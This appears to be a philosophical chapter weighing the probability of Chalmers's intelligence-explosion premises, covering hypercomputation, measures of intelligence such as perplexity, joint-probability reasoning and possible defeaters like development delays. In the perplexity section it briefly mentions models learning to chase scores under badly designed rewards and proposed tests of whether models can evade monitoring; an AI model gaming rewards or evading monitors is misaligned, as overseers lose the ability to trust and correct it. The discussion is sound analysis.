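In support of line 3, the authors reported searching believers' writings for "even an atom of an account" and finding none. The account they wanted would have to state the difference between the functions that people can compute and those that AI+ can compute. A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, as squaring assigns 9 to 3.

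### Knowledge without an explanation

Line 2 is false as a general principle. People knew that some things are hotter than others long before anyone knew that heat is the motion of molecules. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster knows that the grandmaster is better at chess, but cannot explain what the grandmaster does differently.

The principle fails for predictions too. A horse breeder in 1800 could expect mating the fastest horses to produce faster ones, without knowing what makes a horse fast. AI developers are in a similar position when they train many versions of a model and keep the ones that do best on tests.

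Believers need a test for the gap, but not a theory of it. The beginner can't explain the grandmaster's skill but knows that being better at chess means winning more games, and the breeder can time the horses over a mile. Someone who predicts AI+ likewise needs some way to tell whether a machine is more intelligent than every person. Without one, it is unclear what the prediction means, and nobody can sensibly call it probable or improbable.

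### Why computable functions are the wrong test

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that does what a clerk can do by following rules with pencil and paper. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Given the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some of these Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other from a description of it on the tape.

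An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from 1985 could therefore compute every function that a modern data centre can.

A person of modest ability who follows rules carefully could work through any program by hand, given unlimited paper and patience. Einstein could have done the same, but unless human minds can compute more than Turing machines, he could not have computed any function that the other person couldn't. So if greater intelligence required being able to compute more functions, Einstein would not have been more intelligent than anyone else who can follow rules.

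One could instead ask which function a system computes when it isn't given a program to follow. A person's behaviour is a function from everything the person has seen and heard to what they do next. The demand is then easy to meet, because AI+ would respond correctly to many problems that every person gets wrong.

The authors considered replies of this kind, such as that AI+ will play better chess than any person, solve larger logic puzzles or score higher on intelligence tests. They objected that such feats may need only speed. A known algorithm plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, and the authors would not be impressed if aliens ran it on very fast hardware. They added that AI research was already producing machines of this sort, and that nobody regarded them as a great leap beyond human intelligence. They expected computers to coordinate all the world's vehicles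 soon enough, but said these would be "just fast processors".

But two systems can also differ in method. Suppose that two identical computers add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is a billion. One adds them one at a time, which takes about a billion additions. The other uses the formula

n(n + 1) / 2

and finishes in three operations. They compute the same function on the same hardware, yet one does it hundreds of millions of times more efficiently. Finding methods like this is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

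The aliens' chess algorithm resembles the computer that adds the numbers one at a time. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible chess positions, so nobody has been able to run the algorithm from the start of a game. Strong chess programs instead examine a tiny fraction of the continuations and judge the resulting positions well.

Mathematical proof is similar. Even a blind search would have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis eventually. If that made finding it trivial, most human proofs would be trivial too.

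In a footnote, the authors did allow one kind of superintelligence, a machine that has access to all the world's digital information and might do unprecedented things, such as preventing crimes by reading criminals' emails. They called this idea coherent and perhaps even likely to come true, but denied that it involved any "fundamentally new functionality". Even so, such a machine would be weighty by their own definition, since people who knew it was coming would change their behavior. Believers who expect this kind of machine have said what they expect.

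### The Turing limit

If AI+ must be able to compute functions that people following rules cannot, it has to compute what no Turing machine can. Computer scientists call this hypercomputation. A hypercomputer could, for example, determine whether any given program eventually stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs.

One imaginary design is the infinite-time Turing machine, which Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis described in 2000. It works like an ordinary Turing machine, except that it can keep running after infinitely many steps. To find out whether a program stops, it writes 0 in a special square and runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to 1. If the square still holds 0 when the machine checks it after infinitely many steps, the program runs forever.

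To do this in a finite time, the machine could take half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, and so on, for a total of one second. No known physical process would make this possible.

Bringsjord built an argument on these levels of computing power in "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle" (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. As Chalmers summarises it, ordinary computers are at level M2 and hypercomputers at level M3. Bringsjord mainly argued that an M2 machine can never create an M3 machine, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also claimed that people are at M3 while AI is confined to M2, so AI can never reach the human level.

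The chapter on faith is more cautious. It treats human hypercomputation only as a possibility, with infinite-time Turing machines as the example. Its argument also requires the assumption that a Turing machine could carry out the process of building AI.

Part of the main claim is a theorem. No ordinary computer can write a program that runs on ordinary computers and determines whether any given program stops. If one could, running the computer and then the program it wrote would solve the halting problem by ordinary computation, which is impossible.

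If this theorem is combined with the demand for new functions, AI+ would count as more intelligent only if it were a hypercomputer, and ordinary AI could never write the program for one. Believers would then lose the argument because of how intelligence is defined, regardless of any evidence about what machines can do.

#### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers's most important reply is that intelligence does not depend on the level of computing power. If people are at M2, that level includes mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it, so AI+ and AI++ could both be M2 machines, which is enough to defeat the main claim.

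Chalmers also argued that an M2 machine might be able to create an M3 machine. The theorem applies to a computer that only writes programs for other computers, but an AI could also observe and manipulate the physical world. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an ordinary AI could direct the construction of a device that uses them. Writing the instructions might be an easy computation even if no computer could do what the finished device does.

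Chalmers saw little reason to believe that people are hypercomputers. Elsewhere, Bringsjord had relied on Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. According to the argument, people can see that this statement is true, so their minds cannot be such a system. But people can know that it is true only if they know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to describe a human mind.

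Finally, even if people are hypercomputers, engineers might build a device that uses the same natural process as the brain, as Chalmers had also said in answer to Penrose. Bringsjord assumed without argument that people's resources for creating AI are limited to M2, and it is hard to see why they would be if people are at M3. However, finding and copying an unknown process in the brain could take more than a century, so this possibility slightly lowers the probability that the first premise comes true by 2112.

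Another reason to doubt that the human level is out of reach for ordinary computers is that a person receives only a finite amount of information from the senses in a lifetime. In principle, a table could list every sequence of sensations a person might have, in as much detail as anyone can perceive, together with what that person would do next. The table would be enormous but finite, and a Turing machine can look up an entry in any finite table. So even if brains were hypercomputers, no theorem would prevent a Turing machine from behaving as a person does. Whether anyone could build such a machine without the table is a practical question.

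#### Anissimov's reply

In a comment in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, the futurist Michael Anissimov replied that the simplest explanation of decades of evidence from cognitive science is that the brain works like a massively parallel Turing machine. He also relied on the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step method can. If intelligence is a collection of such methods, as most cognitive scientists suppose, a Turing machine can be intelligent.

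This is a good reason to think it improbable that people are hypercomputers, but it does not prove that they aren't. Someone who thinks that minds exceed Turing machines will deny that intelligence consists only of step-by-step methods, and Anissimov acknowledged that not everyone accepts that it does.

He also suspected that people start from a feeling that humans are special and then look for arguments to support it. Earlier beliefs of this kind, such as that humans are separate from the animal kingdom, turned out to be wrong. That is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it does not show what is wrong with them. He thought a single paragraph about the Turing limit contained the substance of the chapter, so he did not answer the argument about the gap.

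### Descriptions of the gap

Vinge answered that argument in his own comment. He thought most people find it hardest to accept that a mind equivalent to a human one could run on a computer at all. The Turing test, in which a machine has to converse as well as a person, is a moderately good criterion for that. In 1993 he had used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that passes the test and is then run much faster, and he considered this as specific a goal as the test itself.

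A human mind running a thousand times faster would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. It could easily outperform any person on a task with a deadline. But Chalmers's definitions do not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, so this "weak superhumanity", as Vinge called it, would not make the second premise true. Vinge chose the word "weak" because he too believed that superhuman intelligence would involve much more than speed.

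Another description of the gap comes from a version of the argument in which Chalmers (2010) replaced intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. If a second ability, such as doing science, tends to increase along with the first, then both will grow, absent defeaters. On this version, AI+ could be a machine that programs better than the best human programmer, and a contest could settle whether such a machine exists. The weak point is the link between the two abilities, because machines might improve greatly at programming while other abilities that people care about lag behind.

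The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously.

A measure need not be centred on humans, however. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a system π as

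Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives out a limited total of rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the system can expect to obtain in the environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. A machine is across the gap if its score is higher than any person's.

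This definition is exact, and it allows ordinary computers to have very different scores. It was also available in 2012. Hutter had written one of the other commentaries on Chalmers's paper, and Chalmers counted him among the four contributors who wholeheartedly expected a singularity. The authors were therefore mistaken to report that believers had offered no account at all, though Hutter's is not the kind they wanted.

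Legg and Hutter's measure is less useful in practice. No program can calculate K for every environment, and nobody could test a person in all of them. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so choosing a different language can change which environments count most and therefore which of two systems scores higher.

François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On that view, a machine would have crossed the gap if it learned unfamiliar tasks with less practice than the quickest human learner needs. A machine that learned a thousand skills from vast amounts of data might still fail this test.

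### Whether intelligence has a scale

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks that no such measure can work. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. There is no scientific evidence for any particular order. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at most of what people do well. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from human minds without being above them. Like Bringsjord, he compares the belief in superhuman AI to a religious one.

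Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale of intelligence. They point out that a claim of exponential growth in intelligence needs such a scale to plot the growth on.

But some comparisons do not need a scale. Let sᵢ(X) be the score of system X on task i. Suppose that a machine M scores at least as high as a person P on every task and higher on some. Then, for any positive weights wᵢ,

Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(M) > Σ wᵢ · sᵢ(P).

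A machine that is better than every person at every task counts as more intelligent however the tasks are weighted. So the idea of a machine more intelligent than every person is meaningful even if nobody can agree on the weights. The weights matter only when the machine is better at some tasks and a person is better at others.

Kelly would reply that no machine will ever be ahead on everything. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind cannot beat specialised ones at their own tasks, and that after two hundred years of industry no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. The example is a good warning, but the trade-off is weaker for software. A pocket knife has room for only a few tools, but an AI system can include a chess program, a calculator and thousands of other specialised tools and use whichever one suits the task.

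Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages, because machines work so differently from brains. If they are right, no machine will pass the strict test of beating people at every task. But people also fail that test against mice, which are better at following a scent, and hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. A reasonable test for AI+ is whether the machine comes out ahead on nearly every sensible weighting of mental tasks, even if people remain better at a few tasks.

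AI++ is harder to define in this way. Chalmers requires it to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and comparing those distances requires a scale. Counting the tasks on which one system beats another shows which is ahead but not how far. The third premise is therefore vaguer than the second, and two people could agree about everything a machine can do but disagree about whether it is AI++.

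### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a single number for tracking the intelligence of AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

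−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to this number. A model that always gave a probability of one half to each of two tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it into a smaller file.

OpenAI's figures come from testing models on its own internal code:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
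|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. About a week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people.

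Such a limit requires a measure of the gap, and perplexity cannot provide one. People predict the next token less accurately than language models did years ago, when those models were plainly less intelligent than people. Perplexity can help to rank models, but it does not measure how far any of them is above or below a person.

Log-perplexity also doesn't show how far one model is ahead of another. Pachocki acknowledges that some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed 38% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30. He expects small improvements in perplexity near the floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

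He lists three other weaknesses of perplexity: developers measure it on different test data, it does not correspond to any task people care about, and it leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. For example, a model that spreads the same total error over 250 tokens instead of 200 has a 20% lower log-perplexity, though it has predicted the text no better. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

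#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve. He called pretraining loss (log-perplexity) an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it was not enough to base a limit on.

His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and o3 a loss of 0.902, but o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. A limit at 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

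Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target. A limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's related concern that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

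These objections are strong against perplexity as a measure of intelligence, and Pachocki himself had conceded part of the main one. They are weaker against his proposal, which would combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan also wanted a combination, but with more weight on what fully trained models can do. He suggested benchmarks for those models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Of these, benchmarks come closest to measuring the gap, because people can attempt the same tasks as the models.

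## The probability of all three premises together

A person can think each of the three premises is more likely than not and still be right to doubt the conclusion, because the argument works only if all three are true.

### Multiplying the steps

Let A, B and C again stand for the arrival of AI, AI+ and AI++. By the chain rule of probability,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B),

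where P(B | A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. If each of the three factors is 0.6, the product is about 0.22. For an even chance overall, each factor has to be about 0.79, the cube root of one half.

The later factors have to be conditional on the earlier steps, which can change the answer considerably. Suppose someone is torn between two views of AI. On the optimistic view, each step has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, and on the pessimistic view it has a 30% chance. Averaging the two gives 60% for each step, and so 0.22 for all three. But the arrival of AI would itself be evidence for the optimistic view, and should raise the chance of AI+ to 75%. If AI+ arrived too, the chance of AI++ should rise to 84%. The correct figure is therefore

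0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 ≈ 0.38.

Tadepalli's simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* contain a milder example. The efficiency condition for an explosion holds in 56% of them and the capability condition in 85%, but both hold in only 49%, slightly less than half. If the two conditions were unrelated, both would hold in about 48%. The actual figure is higher because both depend on how fast companies add researchers, so a simulation that meets one is more likely to meet the other.

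### The weakest-link principle

In the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Bringsjord and his co-authors judged the argument by its weakest step instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.6, this principle gives the conclusion a probability of 0.6 too, nearly three times the 0.216 given by the chain rule.

The principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link gives an upper limit here, since three premises together cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Their joint probability is usually lower than that limit, because each doubtful premise is another way for the argument to fail.

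If each premise has a probability of 0.51, the chance of all three is 0.13, and no rational person would bet on that at even odds. One could object that Chisholm's grades are not numbers and cannot be multiplied, but "probable" still means better than even.

The chapter also conflates the probability of each premise with the probability of all three together. It introduces the claim that the premises "are merely each probable" and then asks whether "the trio" is probable. If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.6 given the steps before it, the probability of all three is only about 0.22.

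### Two readings of the conditional premises

"If there is AI, there will be AI+" can be a claim about what would happen if AI arrived. Its probability is then P(B | A), and the ranges in the earlier sections use this reading. In elementary logic, however, the same sentence means only that either there is no AI or there is AI+. On that reading its probability is

1 − P(A) + P(A) · P(B | A).

Suppose that AI has a probability of 0.2, and AI+ given AI a probability of 0.5. Read as a material conditional, the second premise is true if there is no AI or if there is both AI and AI+, so its probability is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. It is this high mainly because AI is improbable. If the probability of AI rose to 0.9 and the probability of AI+ given AI stayed at 0.5, the premise's probability would fall to 0.55. Someone who thinks AI is improbable must therefore give the second premise a high probability,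 but this doesn't commit them to thinking that AI would probably lead to AI+.

The logician's reading does lead to a simple formula. By Chalmers's definitions, AI++ counts as AI+ and AI+ counts as AI, so there are only three ways to fall short of AI++: no AI, AI without AI+, and AI+ without AI++. Each of these makes exactly one premise false. The chance that the trio fails is therefore the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities of the premises on this reading,

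P(all three) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

When each of the chain's three steps has a probability of 0.6, the premises have probabilities of 0.6, 0.76 and 0.856, and the formula again gives 0.22. The two readings therefore give the same probability for all three premises together, despite giving different probabilities for individual premises.

The formula also shows that the conclusion can be improbable even when every premise is probable. Suppose that AI++ is impossible and the three ways of falling short of it are equally likely. Each premise then has a probability of two-thirds, but the conclusion is certainly false, even though the argument is valid. On this reading, the conclusion is more likely than not only if the probabilities of the three premises average more than 83%.

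### Other routes to AI++

A low probability for the trio is not always a low probability for AI++. In general,

P(AI++) = P(trio) + P(no trio) · P(AI++ | no trio).

If we ignore the separate time limits in Chalmers's version, the last term is zero, because AI++ cannot exist without AI and AI+. The 2012 premises also specify who creates each kind of AI, so a premise could be false even though AI++ arrives, if it arrives some other way.

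The most likely other way to reach AI++ is for people to build AI+ themselves, or to build it together with AI and supply some essential idea. If all three premises have a 0.22 probability of being true together, and AI++ has a 30% chance if at least one is false, then the probability of AI++ is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.3, or about 0.45. A critic who had argued the joint probability of the premises down to 0.22 would have refuted the argument as worded, but would still have to take the possibility of AI++ seriously.

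Chalmers described two more routes. People might enhance their own brains with genetic changes, drugs, surgery, implants or better education, and the enhanced people might find further enhancements. He expected this to be a first stage at best, because biological tissue has limits. The other route starts with a system below the human level that improves itself. His theoretical example was Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code after proving that the change is useful. Nobody had built one by 2010, and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles.

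Brain enhancement and self-improving programs add little to the probability today. Machine learning has advanced far faster than brain enhancement, and a self-improving program would reach the human level before passing it, so that route would produce human-level AI anyway. Of the alternatives, only joint work by people and AI changes the figures much.

### Forecasts with many steps

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. At even odds for each stage, the chance of surviving all six is about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

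Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his explanation, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), forecasters imagine that a surprising stage has come true but raise the later probabilities less than they would if they had seen it happen. They also overlook ways the outcome could happen without one of the stages. Finally, they prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look improbable.

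Yudkowsky's other example was jefftk's own estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. jefftk replied that the estimate did use conditional probabilities, and that there was only one serious route to revival. But he conceded that an early version had included so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75%.

jefftk also defended the method in general. Businesses estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass from one step to the next, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final number. He is right, but a business can measure each rate on thousands of people, and there is no such data on how often civilisations that build AI+ go on to build AI++.

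Splitting can also mislead in the other direction. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction from misaligned AI. The blogger had conditioned each stage on the ones before, and had noted that people also err by forgetting to multiply. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but objected to using vague figures from an "outside view" for the stages. Someone could just as well give humanity a seemingly optimistic 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction, though nobody has a reason to choose 99% for the year 2093.

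#### Ten steps to 2043

A 2023 forecast about AI itself shows these problems in more detail. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They divided the path to it into ten steps, estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%.

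| Step | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary algorithms | 60% | Open, since models still learn poorly on the job |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Achieved in some fields where a computer can check answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Probably met for much of the work that AI can do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Open |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Open, but the supply of AI computation has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022 |
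| No derailment by regulation | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | None so far |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | None so far |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | None so far |

The step they thought least likely has progressed the most. Chan and colleagues estimate that a researcher's working day is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. At 25 dollars an hour for eight hours, that works out to 400 dollars per million tokens, far more than developers usually charge. This comparison doesn't cover the cost of work that AI cannot yet do, such as most physical jobs.

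If we raise algorithms to 90%, running costs to 90%, fast learning to 80%, and chips and electricity to 80%, and leave the other factors unchanged, the joint probability is still only 12%. With ten factors, large increases in several of them are not enough to make the outcome likely.

The five derailment factors, which together give a 62% chance of failure, are part of the reason. Including them makes sense only if the first five figures are conditional on there being no wars, bans or depressions. Ordinary forecasts would already account for such events. And if all five technical steps have happened by 2043, nothing can have derailed them beforehand, and little time is left for anything to do so afterwards. Without the derailment factors, the revised figures give a probability of 31%.

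Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. An AI that learned no faster than a person could still learn most jobs by 2043 if it existed by 2030, and an AI good at research could help design the robots and chips. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a demanding target, which excluded even superhuman AI if it was expensive. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the first premise, whose deadline is also 69 years later. Their forecast could still come true, but 0.4% was much too low given what was uncertain in 2023.

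The argument from the three premises is less prone to these faults because it has only three steps, and they are the ones the two sides dispute. The tendency towards middling figures could still affect the third premise, where the evidence is thin and a range centred on 70% may partly reflect ignorance.

### Defeaters

The ranges for the premises already allow for defeaters, so multiplying by another factor would count them twice, as the 2043 forecast may have done. But it helps to separate them, because doubts about what machines can do are different from doubts about whether people will let them. If a lasting defeater is one that prevents AI++ until the deadline, then

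P(AI++) = P(no lasting defeater) · P(AI++ | no lasting defeater).

Chalmers was arguing about the last factor. If it is 59% and lasting defeaters have a probability of 8%, the overall probability is 54%.

A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives that 8% over the 86 years to 2112, and a risk of 1% a year gives 58%. Both annual figures sound small and neither has much evidence behind it, so Harms's warning applies here too. The lower figure is closer to the assumption behind the earlier ranges. A defeater has to last, and most wars and depressions would only delay work on AI.

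AI companies' slowdowns so far have been much too short to count. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company announced the delay on 30 November, said that no incident had prompted it, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) notes that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

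The AI Futures Project modelled how far the delay sets back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days and thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed a training run without stopping its research. When the run begins, it can use whatever methods researchers have found in the meantime.

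Lifland expects longer delays from waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model for AI research until some time after developing it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. If it kept to this throughout the acceleration, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that automates nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but even delays ten times as long would not matter to a deadline in 2112.

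Some people also advocate much longer delays. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. This would be a drastic change for the companies, but it would still leave 72 years before the deadline. The proposal's authors think that people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it.

A lasting defeater would require agreement among rivals. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models six to 12 months behind, so if one company stopped alone, another would soon take its place. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported an earlier call by Amodei to slow down, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Governments may become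 more willing to agree to a ban as AI gets more dangerous. Even then, the ban would have to hold in every capable country for decades, while the hardware needed to break it became cheaper and the knowledge became easier to get.

### The combined estimate

The table combines the probability ranges for the three premises. The standard for AI is an average person's performance at every ordinary mental task. The middle column uses the midpoint of each range.

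| By 2112 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | 90% | 93.5% | 97% |
| If there is AI, it will create AI+ | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |
| If there is AI+, it will create AI++ | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| **All three premises, as worded in 2012** | **37%** | **54%** | **74%** |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+, whoever creates it | 90% | 93.5% | 97% |
| **AI++, whoever creates AI+** | **45%** | **61%** | **80%** |

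In the middle case, it is therefore slightly more likely than not that all three premises are true, and AI++ is about seven percentage points more likely than that. Setting defeaters aside, as Chalmers did, would raise each middle figure by roughly five percentage points.

The low and high columns show the results if every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, the plausible range for all three premises together would shrink to about 41–67%. The errors are probably related to some extent, since a person who overrates machine learning will overrate it at every step, so the right range is probably wider than 41–67% but narrower than the one in the columns.

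All three steps must happen by the same deadline, which is easy to miss when simply multiplying their probabilities. If AI arrived in 2100, only 12 years would remain for the other two steps. As a check, suppose that AI has a 75% chance of arriving by 2065 and a further 18.5% chance of arriving later. If AI++ follows by the same route in 65% of the early cases and 25% of the late ones, the probability of all three premises together is 53%, almost the same as in the middle column.

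Making the definition of AI stricter or looser changes the combined probability less than one might expect, because a stricter definition makes the first premise less probable but the second more probable.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the third premise. With the other two at their midpoints, raising it from 55% to 85% raises the probability of all three from 42% to 66%. Moving the second premise across its range changes the result by about ten points. Moving the first, which Bringsjord and his co-authors attacked hardest in 2012, changes it by four.

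## Does a low probability make belief unreasonable?

The middle estimate of the probability that all three premises are true is only slightly above 50%, and a cautious reader could reasonably go below 40%. That reader should not expect all three to be true. But many of the people accused of fideism think only that a singularity has a serious chance of happening, and they act on that chance.

### Belief and credence

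Believing something outright means regarding it as true, while a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020), the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson gives the example of someone who believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but has a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

A low credence can be reasonable, such as a 20% credence in a claim that the evidence makes 20% likely. If the three premises are unlikely to all be true, that would count only against believing all three outright, and only if outright belief requires a high credence.

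The Lockean thesis holds that a low probability does make belief unreasonable. On this view, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. Richard Foley named the thesis after some remarks by John Locke. Paul Silva reports in *The Lockean Thesis* that there is little agreement on how high the credence must be, except that the threshold lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.

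Philosophers test the thesis with two paradoxes. In the lottery paradox, exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win, so each has a 99.9% chance of losing. If the threshold is lower than that, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to believe any combination of one's rational beliefs, then it is rational to believe that every ticket will lose, although everyone knows that one will win.

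The preface paradox concerns an author who has checked every claim in a book. If the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9% likely to be true, the author can reasonably believe each of them. Yet the chance that all are true is only 37%, so the author can also reasonably write in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. If beliefs can always be combined, the author has to believe that the book is free of mistakes while thinking that it probably isn't.

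A common response is to give up the rule about combining beliefs. Silva points out that twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have a probability of only about 0.28 of all being true, so anyone who believed the combination could see that it was probably false. Other philosophers keep the rule and give up part of the Lockean thesis, or say that belief requires complete certainty.

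### Weak rationalism and the threshold

Weak rationalism requires only that each premise of a valid argument be probable, so it depends on the rule about combining beliefs. If three premises each have a probability of 0.51, but the probability that all three are true is only 13%, a weak rationalist could believe that the singularity is coming and still offer odds of six to one against it.

Some philosophers think the author in the preface paradox should believe the whole book. Their view gives weak rationalism little support, because every claim in the book is almost certain, whereas a claim that is barely more likely than not is a poor candidate for outright belief even on its own.

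It is better to apply the probability threshold for belief to the conclusion. If the threshold is 90% and the three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 96.5%, given the steps before it. If each had a probability of exactly 90%, a person could believe that each step would follow the one before, but the chance of all three would be 73%, which is too low for belief in the conclusion.

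By this standard, which requires a credence of at least 0.9, the evidence justifies neither outright belief that all three premises are true nor outright belief that at least one is false. The reasonable attitude is to suspend judgement and hold a credence somewhere in the middle.

Even a high credence may not be enough for belief. Jackson repeats an example from Lara Buchak in which someone steals your phone from a room containing only Jake and Barbara. Suppose men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, and you know nothing else about the two of them. Your credence that Jake took it should be about 0.91, but many philosophers deny that you should believe he did, because none of your evidence is about Jake in particular.

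Someone who expects superintelligence only because most experts do, or because a curve has been rising, may be in a similar position. They would have more than statistical evidence if they could also explain why better AI would speed up AI research.

### Vinge's scenarios and signs

Vinge thought the 2012 chapter required the wrong kind of support. In his comment in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, he wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that scientists do better by combining reasoning with experiments designed to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. Forecasters of technology can rarely run such experiments, so he recommended that they consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He had taken this approach in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*.

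Public health officials prepare for epidemics in a similar way. They cannot deduce that a new strain of influenza will spread, but they can plan for the possibility and monitor hospital admissions, and people don't generally regard this as acting on faith.

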